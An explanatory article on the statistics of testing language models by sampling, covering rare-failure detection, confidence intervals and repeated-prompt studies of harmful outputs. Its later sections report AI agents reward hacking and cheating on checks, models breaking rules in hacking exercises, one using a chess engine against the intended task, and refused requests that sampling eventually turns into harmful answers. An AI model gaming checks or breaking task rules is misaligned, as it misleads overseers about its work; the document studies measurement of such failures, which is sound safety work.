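# Test resolution and lack of control when language models are evaluated by sampling

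## What does a tester learn by sampling a language model?

A common way to evaluate a language model is to sample it. The tester sends the model a set of prompts, grades one or more responses to each, and uses the share of bad responses to estimate how often the model will produce bad output in use. The tester only needs to send text and read the replies, so the method works even on commercial models that expose nothing else.

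Testing a language model by sampling has two weaknesses. If a model produces some bad output once in a hundred thousand responses, a test that draws a few hundred will almost certainly miss it. The tester also chooses the prompt but can't control which of the many possible responses comes back. *Validating Large Language Models with ReLM* (Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis, 2022) introduced the usual names for these weaknesses, limited test resolution and uncontrollability, while discussing how to find out whether a model knows George Washington's birthday.

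### From probabilities to text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In practice the unit is the token, which is a word or a piece of one. In the book's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary is cut down to four tokens. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities and picks again, until it picks a special token that marks the end. The text that follows the prompt is a continuation, and a complete continuation is a response.

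Each step depends on everything before it, so the probability of a whole response is a product. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

In the textbook example, "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", so about 34% of continuations start with "all the". The product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. Nearly every long response is therefore improbable, even an ordinary one. Testers seldom care about one exact string; they care about the total probability of all the responses that would count as bad. Papers often report the logarithm of a probability, which turns the product into a sum. The closer the logarithm is to zero, the more probable the text.

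These probabilities do not yet settle what text comes out. That takes a decoding rule, the procedure for picking a token at each step. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Plain sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. Temperature sampling first reshapes the probabilities: the model computes a raw score $u_i$ for each token, and the rule divides every score by a temperature $\tau$ before converting scores to probabilities,

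$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

so that a temperature below 1 favours the tokens that were already likely, and a temperature above 1 evens things out. Top-k sampling throws away all but the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales the rest to add up to one. Top-p sampling does the same with a movable cutoff, keeping the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

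The cutoffs exist because plain sampling produced poor text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), which introduced top-p, traced the incoherence of sampled text to tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together probable enough to be sampled often. Searching for the most probable text instead produced repetitive loops.

The choice of rule matters more to a tester than it may seem. The table applies each rule to the four-token example. The figures in the temperature rows come from Jurafsky and Martin, and the others follow from the definitions.

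| Decoding rule | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a response fails exactly when it begins with "that". The same model then fails in 8% of responses under plain sampling, in 2% at temperature 0.5, and never under the last three rules. The failure rate therefore depends on the decoding rule as well as the model, so a test that finds no failures under greedy decoding is weak evidence about a product that samples at temperature 1.

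Kuchnik and colleagues point out that, with no cutoff, practically every string has a probability above zero. A tester therefore has to ask how often a model produces a given sentence, since it *can* produce practically any sentence.

### The judge

Somebody, or something, has to decide whether a response counts as a failure, meaning that it has the unwanted property the test is looking for. This judge may be a person, a program that compares strings, or another language model. Write $J(x,y) = 1$ when the judge calls response $y$ to prompt $x$ a failure, and 0 otherwise. The failure probability of the prompt is then

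$$p(x) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, J(x,y)$$

which is the chance that one sampled response to that prompt is a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the name "elicitation probability" for it. Nobody can compute the sum directly, because it runs over far too many responses. Naive sampling estimates it: draw some responses from the model as it stands and take the share that fail.

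The judge is an easily overlooked part of the test that is hard to get right. *Replicating ReLM Results* (Adamson and Song, 2025) gives the example of a question whose answer is March 15. An exact-match program will reject "March 15th" and "The Ides of March". A human or a model would accept both, but costs more and has its own biases. Such difficulties have long pushed testers towards multiple choice, where grading is trivial.

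### Washington's birthday

Kuchnik and colleagues asked GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, to complete the sentence "George Washington was born on". The correct date is February 22, 1732.

In the multiple-choice version, the candidates are February 23, 1973; March 30, 1973; February 1, 1873; and February 22, 1732. The tester computes the probability of each option as a continuation, without sampling, and counts the most probable as the model's answer. This requires access to the model's probabilities. With text access alone, the tester can list the options in the prompt and ask for a letter. The log probabilities were −24.4, −24.1, −29.3 and −4.1, respectively. If these are natural logarithms, the correct date, February 22, 1732, is almost 500 million times as probable as the runner-up.

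But the wrong options are all at least 141 years off. A model that had learned only the year 1732 would pass just as easily, so a pass doesn't show whether the model knows the full date or only the year. In their talk slides, Kuchnik and colleagues add an even weaker test, in which the wrong options are January 1 of the years 3000, 4000 and 5000. A model can pass that test just by favouring dates in the past.

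The four-option question did separate two models, since the small version of GPT-2 failed it, but it was too coarse to reveal much about the better one. Real benchmarks can have this flaw too. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often answer multiple-choice questions from popular benchmarks without seeing the question, presumably because the options give the answer away.

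A tester can instead drop the options and let the model write freely. GPT-2 XL's continuations included July 4, 1732 and the correct date, but also "this day in 1732" and "a farm". The last two are hard to call wrong, because the truth of "this day in 1732" depends on the day it is read, and "a farm" is a sensible answer to a question about place. The paper puts the number of strings the model might write at $63^{17}$, about $4 \times 10^{30}$, of which a minuscule share have anything to do with dates. The tester wants a date but cannot restrict the output to dates, and so has to grade other kinds of answers too.

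A current model, trained to follow instructions, will nearly always give a date if the prompt asks for one, which removes most of the answers about farms that older models gave. But the tester still cannot choose which date the model writes, and so cannot see how a date that did not come up compares with one that did.

The third version of the test compares all dates. Kuchnik and colleagues used ReLM, their system for querying a model about a specified set of strings, to rank every continuation of the form month, day, year, a set they put at 3.6 million dates. July 4, 1732 ranked first, with a log probability of −3.6. November 22, 1732 had −3.8, and the correct date, February 22, 1732, had −4.1. GPT-2 XL's top-ranked date therefore had the right year but the wrong month and day, perhaps because July 4 appears so often in text about the founding of the United States. On the same assumption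 about logarithms, this date was about 1.6 times as probable as the correct one. The multiple-choice test could not have shown this, because July 4 was not among the options.

This result comes from one sentence tried on one family of models, and the replication by Adamson and Song covered other experiments from the paper but not this one. The argument hardly depends on the exact numbers, however, because any question whose wrong options all miss the year has the same blind spot.

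The paper identifies one fault in each format. The caption for its example describes the four options as "limiting test resolution", while the text says free response "seems impossible to control". The talk slides present the choice as "Limited Test Resolution or Uncontrollability". Neither the paper nor the slides formally define these terms.

### Resolution and control when failures are rare

The resolution of a test is the smallest difference it can detect. In the birthday example, that was the difference between knowing a year and knowing a date. A tester looking for dangerous or offensive output mostly wants to distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails occasionally. Resolution here is the lowest failure rate at which the test would probably show at least one failure. This extends the term as used by Kuchnik and colleagues, who applied it to answer options that were too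 coarse and did not discuss how many samples it takes to see a rare event. In both cases, two different models get the same score. For example, a model that fails once in a thousand responses will give ten clean responses out of ten in about 99 of every 100 tests, the same result as a model that never fails.

Uncontrollability is the tester's inability to choose which of the possible continuations the model produces. It is partly due to randomness. Cybenko, Ackerman and Lintilhac (2024) note in *TEL'M*, a proposed methodology for testing language models, that responses depend on random number generators that end users typically do not control. Controlling the generator would not help much, because fixing the random numbers reproduces the same response, which is useful for checking a result but does not let the tester pick the response. For example, a tester may want to know what a model writes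 once it has started to go along with a dangerous request. If nearly every response opens with a refusal, the tester can only keep sampling until one opens differently.

In the birthday example, restricting the answers gave the tester control but reduced resolution, and lifting the restriction did the reverse. A test for rare failures usually has free-form responses and a limited number of draws, so it suffers from both poor resolution and lack of control. These problems also make each other worse. A tester who cannot steer the model towards a suspicious continuation has to wait for it to turn up by chance, and the wait grows as the continuation gets rarer. Where steering is possible, it can show that a bad continuation exists, but the tester still has to work out how often it would appear without steering.

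### Rare responses and rare prompts

So far "rare" has covered two situations that call for different tests. A failure may be rare among the responses to a single prompt, or the prompt that triggers it may be rare among all the prompts people send.

To keep them apart one needs the prompt distribution, the population from which the prompts come. Cybenko and colleagues define it by the intended use of the model; one of their examples is the set of prompts that ChatGPT received in 2023. Call it $D$. The overall failure rate is the average failure probability over that population:

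$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,p(x)\,]$$

Two hypothetical models each fail on average once per thousand responses. Model A has a failure probability of 0.001 on every prompt, while Model B always fails on one prompt in every thousand and never fails on the rest. A tester who draws 1,000 prompts at random and samples one response to each has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure with either model. The number of failures gives no evidence about which model is being tested.

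A tester can distinguish the two models by repeating a prompt that has produced a failure, because model B will fail again and model A almost certainly will not. Any prompt can reveal model A's failures if the tester draws thousands of responses. Testing model B requires more prompts, or better guesses about which ones to try, since a second response to the same prompt adds no information. Greedy decoding would expose model B as soon as the tester tried a prompt that triggers the failure. With model A, it returns one fixed response per prompt, most likely a harmless one, so repeating the prompt doesn't help.

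The tester also lacks control in a different way with each model. With model A, the tester knows what to send but cannot make the failure appear on demand. The tester chooses the prompts for model B and so could produce the failure at will, but does not know which prompt causes it. Users face different risks too. Anyone can get a failure from model A by asking often enough, while most users of model B could ask many times without seeing one.

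Real models fall somewhere between the two, with failure probabilities that vary from prompt to prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that many harmful requests had a low but nonzero chance of producing a harmful response. This is closer to model A than a test with one response per prompt would suggest. An average such as $\mu$ does not show how failures are spread across prompts, so a tester needs to know both how many prompts can produce a failure and how often each one does.

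## How many samples does it take to see a rare bad output?

The easiest case has one prompt, a fixed decoding rule, a judge who makes no mistakes, and a failure probability $p$ that stays the same from draw to draw. A single response is clean with probability $1-p$. If the draws are independent, $n$ responses are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

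When $p$ is small, the approximation holds and only the product $np$ matters. A thousand responses from a model that fails once in a thousand have the same chance of showing at least one failure as a million responses from a model that fails once in a million. The formula also applies when a test draws a new random prompt for each response, with the overall failure rate $\mu$ in place of $p$.

A tester has a 95% chance of seeing a failure when $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$. This is close to $3/p$ because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3. The last column of the table gives the number of responses needed to measure the rate to within about 10%, which is much larger.

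| Failure probability | 50% chance of seeing a failure | 95% chance of seeing a failure | Measuring the rate to about 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 29 | 900 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | about 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | about 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,315 | 299,572 | about 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 693,147 | 2,995,731 | about 100 million |

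The product $np$ is the expected number of failures, which is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* confuses the two. It considers a model that receives a million queries a day and fails on average once per million, and it gives the chance of a harmful output that day as $np$, which is 1. The model would average one failure a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%. About 37% of days would have no failures, another 37% would have exactly one, and 26% would have two or more. The two quantities are close only when $np$ is small. For example, when $np = 0.1$, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5%.

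### What a clean test rules out

Usually the tester doesn't know $p$ and has to reason backwards from the result. Suppose $n$ responses contain no failures. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, if none of n sampled responses is bad, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean responses, the bound is 0.3%. If the product then handles 10 million queries a day, and those queries resemble the test prompts, the clean test is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 30,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one expected failure a day, the tester would need 30 million clean responses, or three days' worth of traffic.

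A test of $n$ samples gives almost no information about how low a failure rate is once the rate falls below roughly $1/n$. The observed share of failures is then nearly always zero, whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$, as Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. To get reliable values for probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, they ran tiny models of one to four layers on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. Even that many inputs would produce only about four occurrences of an output with probability $10^{-9}$.

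The upper bound is a statement about what the data cannot exclude, and many readers will want to know what to expect next. That takes an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test. If every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 was equally plausible, then after $n$ clean responses the chance that the next $m$ are also clean is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

When $m = n$, this probability is about one half, so after 1,000 samples with no bad output, there is a roughly even chance that the next 1,000 will also have none. A tester with good reason to expect a low rate of bad outputs can be more confident, but the extra confidence comes from that reason and not from the test.

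### Intervals when failures do appear

The rule of three only works when there are no failures, but the Clopper-Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to any count. For $k$ failures in $n$ responses, its upper end is the failure probability at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the probability at which $k$ or more would occur 2.5% of the time. When $k$ is zero, the upper end is about $3.7/n$ rather than $3/n$, because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end and the rule of three allows 5%. The calculation uses the exact binomial distribution, so it stays valid for small counts, where "plus or minus two standard errors" is unreliable. The interval is often somewhat wider than it needs to be.

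With one failure in 1,000 responses, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. A single failure therefore proves that the model can fail but provides very little information about how often it does.

Larger counts give more precise estimates. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) in a set of hacking exercises where models had to find hidden strings. The Clopper-Pearson interval is 11.1% to 17.6%. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) and GPT-5.5 (11.4%) both lie inside it, so these figures give little support for ranking the three models.

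How many failures are enough? The number of failures in $n$ responses has mean $np$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, so the relative error of the estimated rate is

$$\frac{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}{np} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Estimating the failure rate $p$ with a standard error of 10% of its value therefore takes about 100 failures, or about $100/p$ responses. Even then, the estimate will miss by more than 10% about a third of the time. Getting within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 384 failures. Measuring a rare failure rate thus takes at least 30 times as many responses as catching one example.

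Comparing two models also takes many samples when both rarely fail. Suppose one fails once in 1,000 responses and the other twice. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a tester needs about 23,500 responses from each model to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. A smaller test will often miss this twofold difference.

A large difference between two prompts can show up in a few samples. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes asking OpenAI's Astra model to play chess as a test of its ability. Astra used a chess engine in 20 of 20 games. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that limited it to the model's own reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five games. This is very good evidence that the new wording had an effect. If it had made no difference, the chance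 that all five engine-free games out of 25 would fall under the new prompt would be 1 in 53,130. The result is poor evidence that the behaviour has gone, because five games without the engine are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 45%.

### More prompts or more repeats?

A tester with a fixed budget of 1,000 responses has to decide how many to draw per prompt, with prompts sampled at random from the prompt distribution. Two hypothetical models both fail once in 2,000 responses on average. In the concentrated model, one prompt in 1,000 fails half the time and the others never fail. In the even model, each response has a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing, whatever the prompt.

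| Prompts × responses per prompt | Chance of catching the concentrated model | Chance of catching the even model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| 500 × 2 | 31.3% | 39.3% |
| 100 × 10 | 9.5% | 39.3% |
| 10 × 100 | 1.0% | 39.3% |

A set of 100 prompts has only about a 10% chance of including one of the concentrated model's bad prompts. If it includes none, sampling more responses to the same prompts won't help. For the even model, the chance of seeing a bad output depends only on the total number of responses.

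In general, with $m$ prompts and $r$ responses to each,

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[(1-p(x))^r\big]\Big)^m$$

The curve $(1-p)^r$ bends upwards, so its average over prompts is at least $(1-\mu)^r$. The chance of detection is therefore at most $1-(1-\mu)^{mr}$, and a test that draws one response from each of $mr$ prompts always reaches that maximum. If new prompts take no extra work or money and the only aim is to see some failure, the tester does best by never repeating a prompt.

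But the supply of fresh prompts is often limited. Experts may have to write them, or the test may use a fixed benchmark of a few hundred. Once every prompt has been sampled, any further samples must be repeats. A tester may also care about one particular prompt, such as a request for help with a weapon, and then needs to measure that prompt's failure probability.

As with models A and B earlier, only sampling the same prompt more than once can distinguish the two models. With two responses to a prompt, the chance that both fail is the average of $p(x)^2$ over prompts, which is 1 in 4,000 for the concentrated model and 1 in 4 million for the even one. A sensible compromise is to sample many prompts once each, then resample only those that failed.

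The repeated responses should not count as if each came from a new prompt, however. When a tester uses the share of failures to estimate $\mu$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{mr}\,\big[1+(r-1)\rho\big], \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p(x))}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how unevenly failures are spread over prompts, from 0 when every prompt has the same failure probability to 1 when every prompt either always fails or never does. In the concentrated model $\rho$ is about 0.5. With ten responses per prompt, the variance is 5.5 times as large as it would be if the responses were independent, so 1,000 responses give as much information as about 180 independent ones.

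### Samples that are not independent

Attempts can be dependent even when prompts aren't repeated, because people who attack a model learn from their own attempts and some are better at it than others. In November 2026, the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition called Hazard Hunt. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times (2.8%). If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval around that rate would be only about 0.03 percentage points wide. But only 1,179 people had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each. A different crowd with a few more or fewer skilled attackers could have produced a noticeably different rate, so the number of people limits the precision more than the number of attempts does.

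AI agents that work together can influence one another more directly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments on reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In a test of ten separate teams of 100 agents, 100 agents might cheat. If they are scattered across the teams and cheat independently, the interval for the cheating rate is 8.2% to 12.0%. If one agent started it and the other 99 in its team copied, the tester has seen one affected team out of ten, and the interval for the share of affected teams is 0.25% to 44.5%.

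Copying is less of a problem when a test finds no cheating. If none of the 1,000 agents cheated, the rule of three still gives an upper bound on how often an agent starts cheating by itself, as long as agents start independently of one another. The bound does not cover how far cheating then spreads, which could be to a whole team.

### How precise are the Frontier Hazard Tracker's cheating rates?

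Gray Swan's tracker, which opened in December 2026, also includes a reward-hacking benchmark for agents working alone. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest, 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times, but neither source gives the total number of runs.

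Five runs in each of 25 scenarios would make 125 runs, and one cheat in 125 is exactly 0.8%. The actual number of runs is probably higher, because 125 equally weighted runs would make every score a multiple of 0.8%, and GPT-6.2 Sol's score is 1.1%. But 125 is still a useful guide to the scale, and one cheat in 125 independent runs has a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.02% to 4.4%.

Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as one from 140 independent runs. With that many runs, the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% could still be chance. A tester would need about 340 independent runs per model for an 80% chance of detecting such a gap, or somewhat fewer if both models tend to produce the bad output in the same scenarios and the tester compares them scenario by scenario.

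The models at the top and bottom of the table still differ clearly after any reasonable allowance for dependence between samples. Even if each scenario counted as a single observation, leaving a sample of 25, the interval for Gemini 3.8 Flash would run from roughly 44% to 82%. The benchmark easily separates models that cheat often from models that seldom do, but it doesn't reliably order the models near the top.

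The average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. A mean of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from one scenario in which the model cheats in one run out of five, or from all 25 scenarios with one cheat in every 125 runs. In the first case, a user whose work resembles the bad scenario would face a rate 25 times the published figure. Gray Swan publishes a breakdown by environment that can narrow this down, though each environment's figure is based on far fewer runs.

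TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan's target is a rate "very close to 0%", because agents get opportunities to cheat many times a day. A benchmark of this size could not confirm that a model had reached that target, since even a perfect score on 125 independent runs would give an upper bound of 2.4%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs, all from scenarios that resemble real work.

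### When to stop

The formulas so far assume that the tester fixed the number of responses in advance. In practice, testers often stop when something happens, and the effect depends on their stopping rule.

A tester who keeps sampling until the first failure will need $1/p$ responses on average. It is tempting to report one failure in $n$ responses as a rate of $1/n$, but early failures inflate this estimate badly. Its average value is

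$$\frac{-p\ln p}{1-p}$$

which for $p = 0.001$ is 0.0069, almost seven times the truth. Continuing to a larger, preset number of failures solves most of the problem. If the tester stops at failure number $k$, with $k$ at least 2, then $(k-1)/(n-1)$ is correct on average. This also gets around an awkward feature of the $100/p$ rule, which tells the tester how many samples to draw only if the tester already knows $p$. Sampling until 100 failures have appeared gives about the same precision without that knowledge, although the tester can't predict the bill.

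The rule of three still holds if a tester stops at the first failure, because the chance of getting through all 1,000 planned responses without a failure is exactly $(1-p)^{1000}$ either way.

Retesting until a batch is clean makes the test less reliable. A model with a failure rate of 0.3% produces no failures in a batch of 1,000 responses about one time in twenty. Someone who runs ten batches has a 40% chance of getting at least one clean batch. Anyone who sees only that batch will conclude that the rate is below 0.3%, so the estimate should include every batch.

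Developers have a better reason to drop old results if they changed the model after each failure, because the earlier batches tested different versions. But a clean batch after many rounds of repair is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developer was going to keep testing until a batch came back clean. A new test of the final version, with the number of samples fixed in advance, avoids this problem.

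### The same problem in safety-critical software

Engineers ran into these limits long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli applied the same formula, $1-(1-p)^n$, to software such as flight controls. One requirement they considered was a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission, or about $10^{10}$ hours between failures on average. Testing a single copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing ten copies in parallel would take 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

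Repairing bugs and projecting the improvement forward did not make the method practical either. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six, and fitted a line to the logarithm of that probability. On that trend, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement. Even if the trend held perfectly, finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

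Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. The failure probabilities multiply only if the versions fail independently, and they argued that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low rates. The same objection applies to a language model with a safety filter. If the model fails once in 1,000 responses and the filter misses one failure in 1,000, the combined rate is one in a million only if that miss rate holds for the failures this model produces.

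In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood similarly concluded that we can scientifically claim only "relatively modest" reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued more hopefully that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the $10^{-9}$ requirement is 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs per second in use, but 1.3 years for a system that receives one per day. They doubted this would help much in practice, partly because checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

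Chatbots are easier to test than flight controls in some respects. A developer can run thousands of copies at once, and few people expect a chatbot to meet a standard of $10^{-9}$. Bringing the bound down to one failure a day at 10 million queries a day requires 30 million clean responses. If each response takes ten seconds to generate and grade, the test needs about 9.5 years of machine time, which 1,000 parallel copies could finish in three and a half days. A large company could afford that. For an agent whose tasks take an hour each, the same number of runs would need about 3,400 years of machine time, or more than three years on 1,000 copies.

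## What does repeated sampling reveal that one response hides?

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* compares a test that samples one response per request with a test that samples a very large number. The researchers took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse. One request is for instructions on writing an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. The researchers added no jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. They sent each request to five models that anyone can download (open-weight models), all of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests.

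They first took one greedy response per request, then drew 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1, for a total of more than three million per model. A small language model trained as a judge scored each response 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as a failure.

| Model | Requests that failed in one greedy response | Requests with at least one failure in 10,000 samples |
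|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy test found 5 requests on which Llama-3.1-8B failed, and the large test found about 232. When asked how to make a fake ID or passport, the model refused in a single sentence in one response, but in another it offered the general steps "for educational purposes", and that response scored 0.75. Some of the rare failures may be false alarms, since the judge scored 10,000 responses per request and could have been wrong about any of them.

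About 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B, the best model in the table, produced no failures, but by the rule of three, each of those requests could still fail with a probability of up to 3 in 10,000.

The two columns differ in decoding rule as well as in the number of responses, so temperature could explain part of the gap, but probably only a little. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) measured the average failure rate of another small model, Gemma 3n E4B, at several temperatures and found that it rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. A change of that size would not raise the share of requests a model fails on from 1.6% to 74%.

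Far fewer repeats can also reveal failures. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B at temperature 0.8. With one response per request, none of their three automated judges recorded a failure. With 100 responses per request, even the judge with the lowest count recorded a failure on half of the requests, and the share was 42% in a rough manual check. They sampled with both top-k and top-p cutoffs, so the failures did not depend on the very improbable tokens that these cutoffs remove.

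The absence of failures in the first round is not very surprising. If half of the 50 requests failed 2% of the time and the rest never failed, a test with one response per request would show no failures about 60% of the time.

### Any failure or the average rate?

The percentages in the table are shares of requests, not of answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests when each was sampled 10,000 times, but most of those requests may have produced only a handful of harmful answers.

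A tester can summarise the same data in two ways. One is the average failure rate $\mu$, estimated by the share of all responses that fail. The other is the any-failure rate, the share of prompts with at least one failure in $k$ responses:

$$\text{any-failure rate} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1-(1-p(x))^k\,\big]$$

The average failure rate and the any-failure rate are equal when $k=1$. Drawing more responses makes the estimate of the average rate more precise but doesn't tend to raise or lower it. The any-failure rate, however, can only rise with $k$. Given enough samples and no cutoff, almost any model would fail on almost any request, so an any-failure rate can't be interpreted unless the tester also reports $k$.

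*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) measured both rates on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, in one test with 5 responses per prompt and a separate test with 150.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate, 5 responses | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Average failure rate, 150 responses | 7.54% | 0.63% |
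| Prompts with any failure, 5 responses | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with any failure, 150 responses | 1,554 | 290 |

Five responses per prompt were plenty for estimating the average, because they add up to more than 28,000 responses, but far too few to identify the prompts that can fail. For Qwen, 790 of the 4,923 prompts with no failures in five responses failed at least once in the longer test.

The failures are also spread unevenly across prompts. If every prompt had a 7.5% chance of failing on each response, about 1,840 prompts would have failed at least once within five responses, and practically all of them within 150. In fact, only 27% of the prompts had failed after 150 responses.

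Broadwater had reported a few months earlier that the estimated failure probability rises with the number of samples before it levels off. More sampling cannot raise the estimate in general, because the observed share of failures is correct on average at any sample size. The estimate rises for a prompt that passes at first and then fails, but it falls for a prompt that happens to fail early.

### Which rate matters?

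The average failure rate matters most for harms that add up, such as insults or bad medical advice. If the test prompts resemble what people send, this rate determines the expected number of failures, however they are spread over prompts.

A persistent user who wants dangerous instructions can ask again after each refusal and stop at the first useful answer. The any-failure rate describes what this person can get when $k$ is the number of attempts they can make. That number may be well below 10,000 on a commercial service, where the provider may notice the same harmful request repeated all day. The user also has to recognise a good answer, which is easy for working malware and harder for a recipe they cannot check.

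The two rates can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model can fail on few requests but does so fairly often, and another can fail on most requests but very rarely:

| | Narrow model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that can fail | 20% | 80% |
| Failure probability of each | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Average failure rate | 0.2% | 0.016% |
| Any-failure rate, 100 samples | 12.7% | 1.6% |
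| Any-failure rate, 10,000 samples | 20.0% | 69.2% |

The broad model looks safer up to about 1,440 samples per request, and the narrow model looks safer beyond that. But among people who ask only once, the narrow model still produces 12.5 times as many failures.

In the 10,000-sample experiment, Llama-3.1-8B at first failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request it had failed on more. A tester who stopped at 100 samples per request would have judged Llama safer. The reversal doesn't show which model produces more harmful responses in total, because that depends on each model's average rate.

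Nguyen and colleagues recommend that testers publish the whole curve, showing how many requests have failed after each number of attempts. Testers can plot it from the responses they already have, and readers can then choose the number of attempts, $k$, that fits their own case.

### Greedy tests of unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular information from a model, such as private data or copyrighted text. A single leak of this information can matter as much as many, and testers have mostly checked for leaks with greedy decoding.

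Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model seemed to have lost the knowledge when it answered with greedy decoding, but it still produced correct answers under sampling. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the probability of a leak was above 10%, though the true probabilities are probably somewhat lower.

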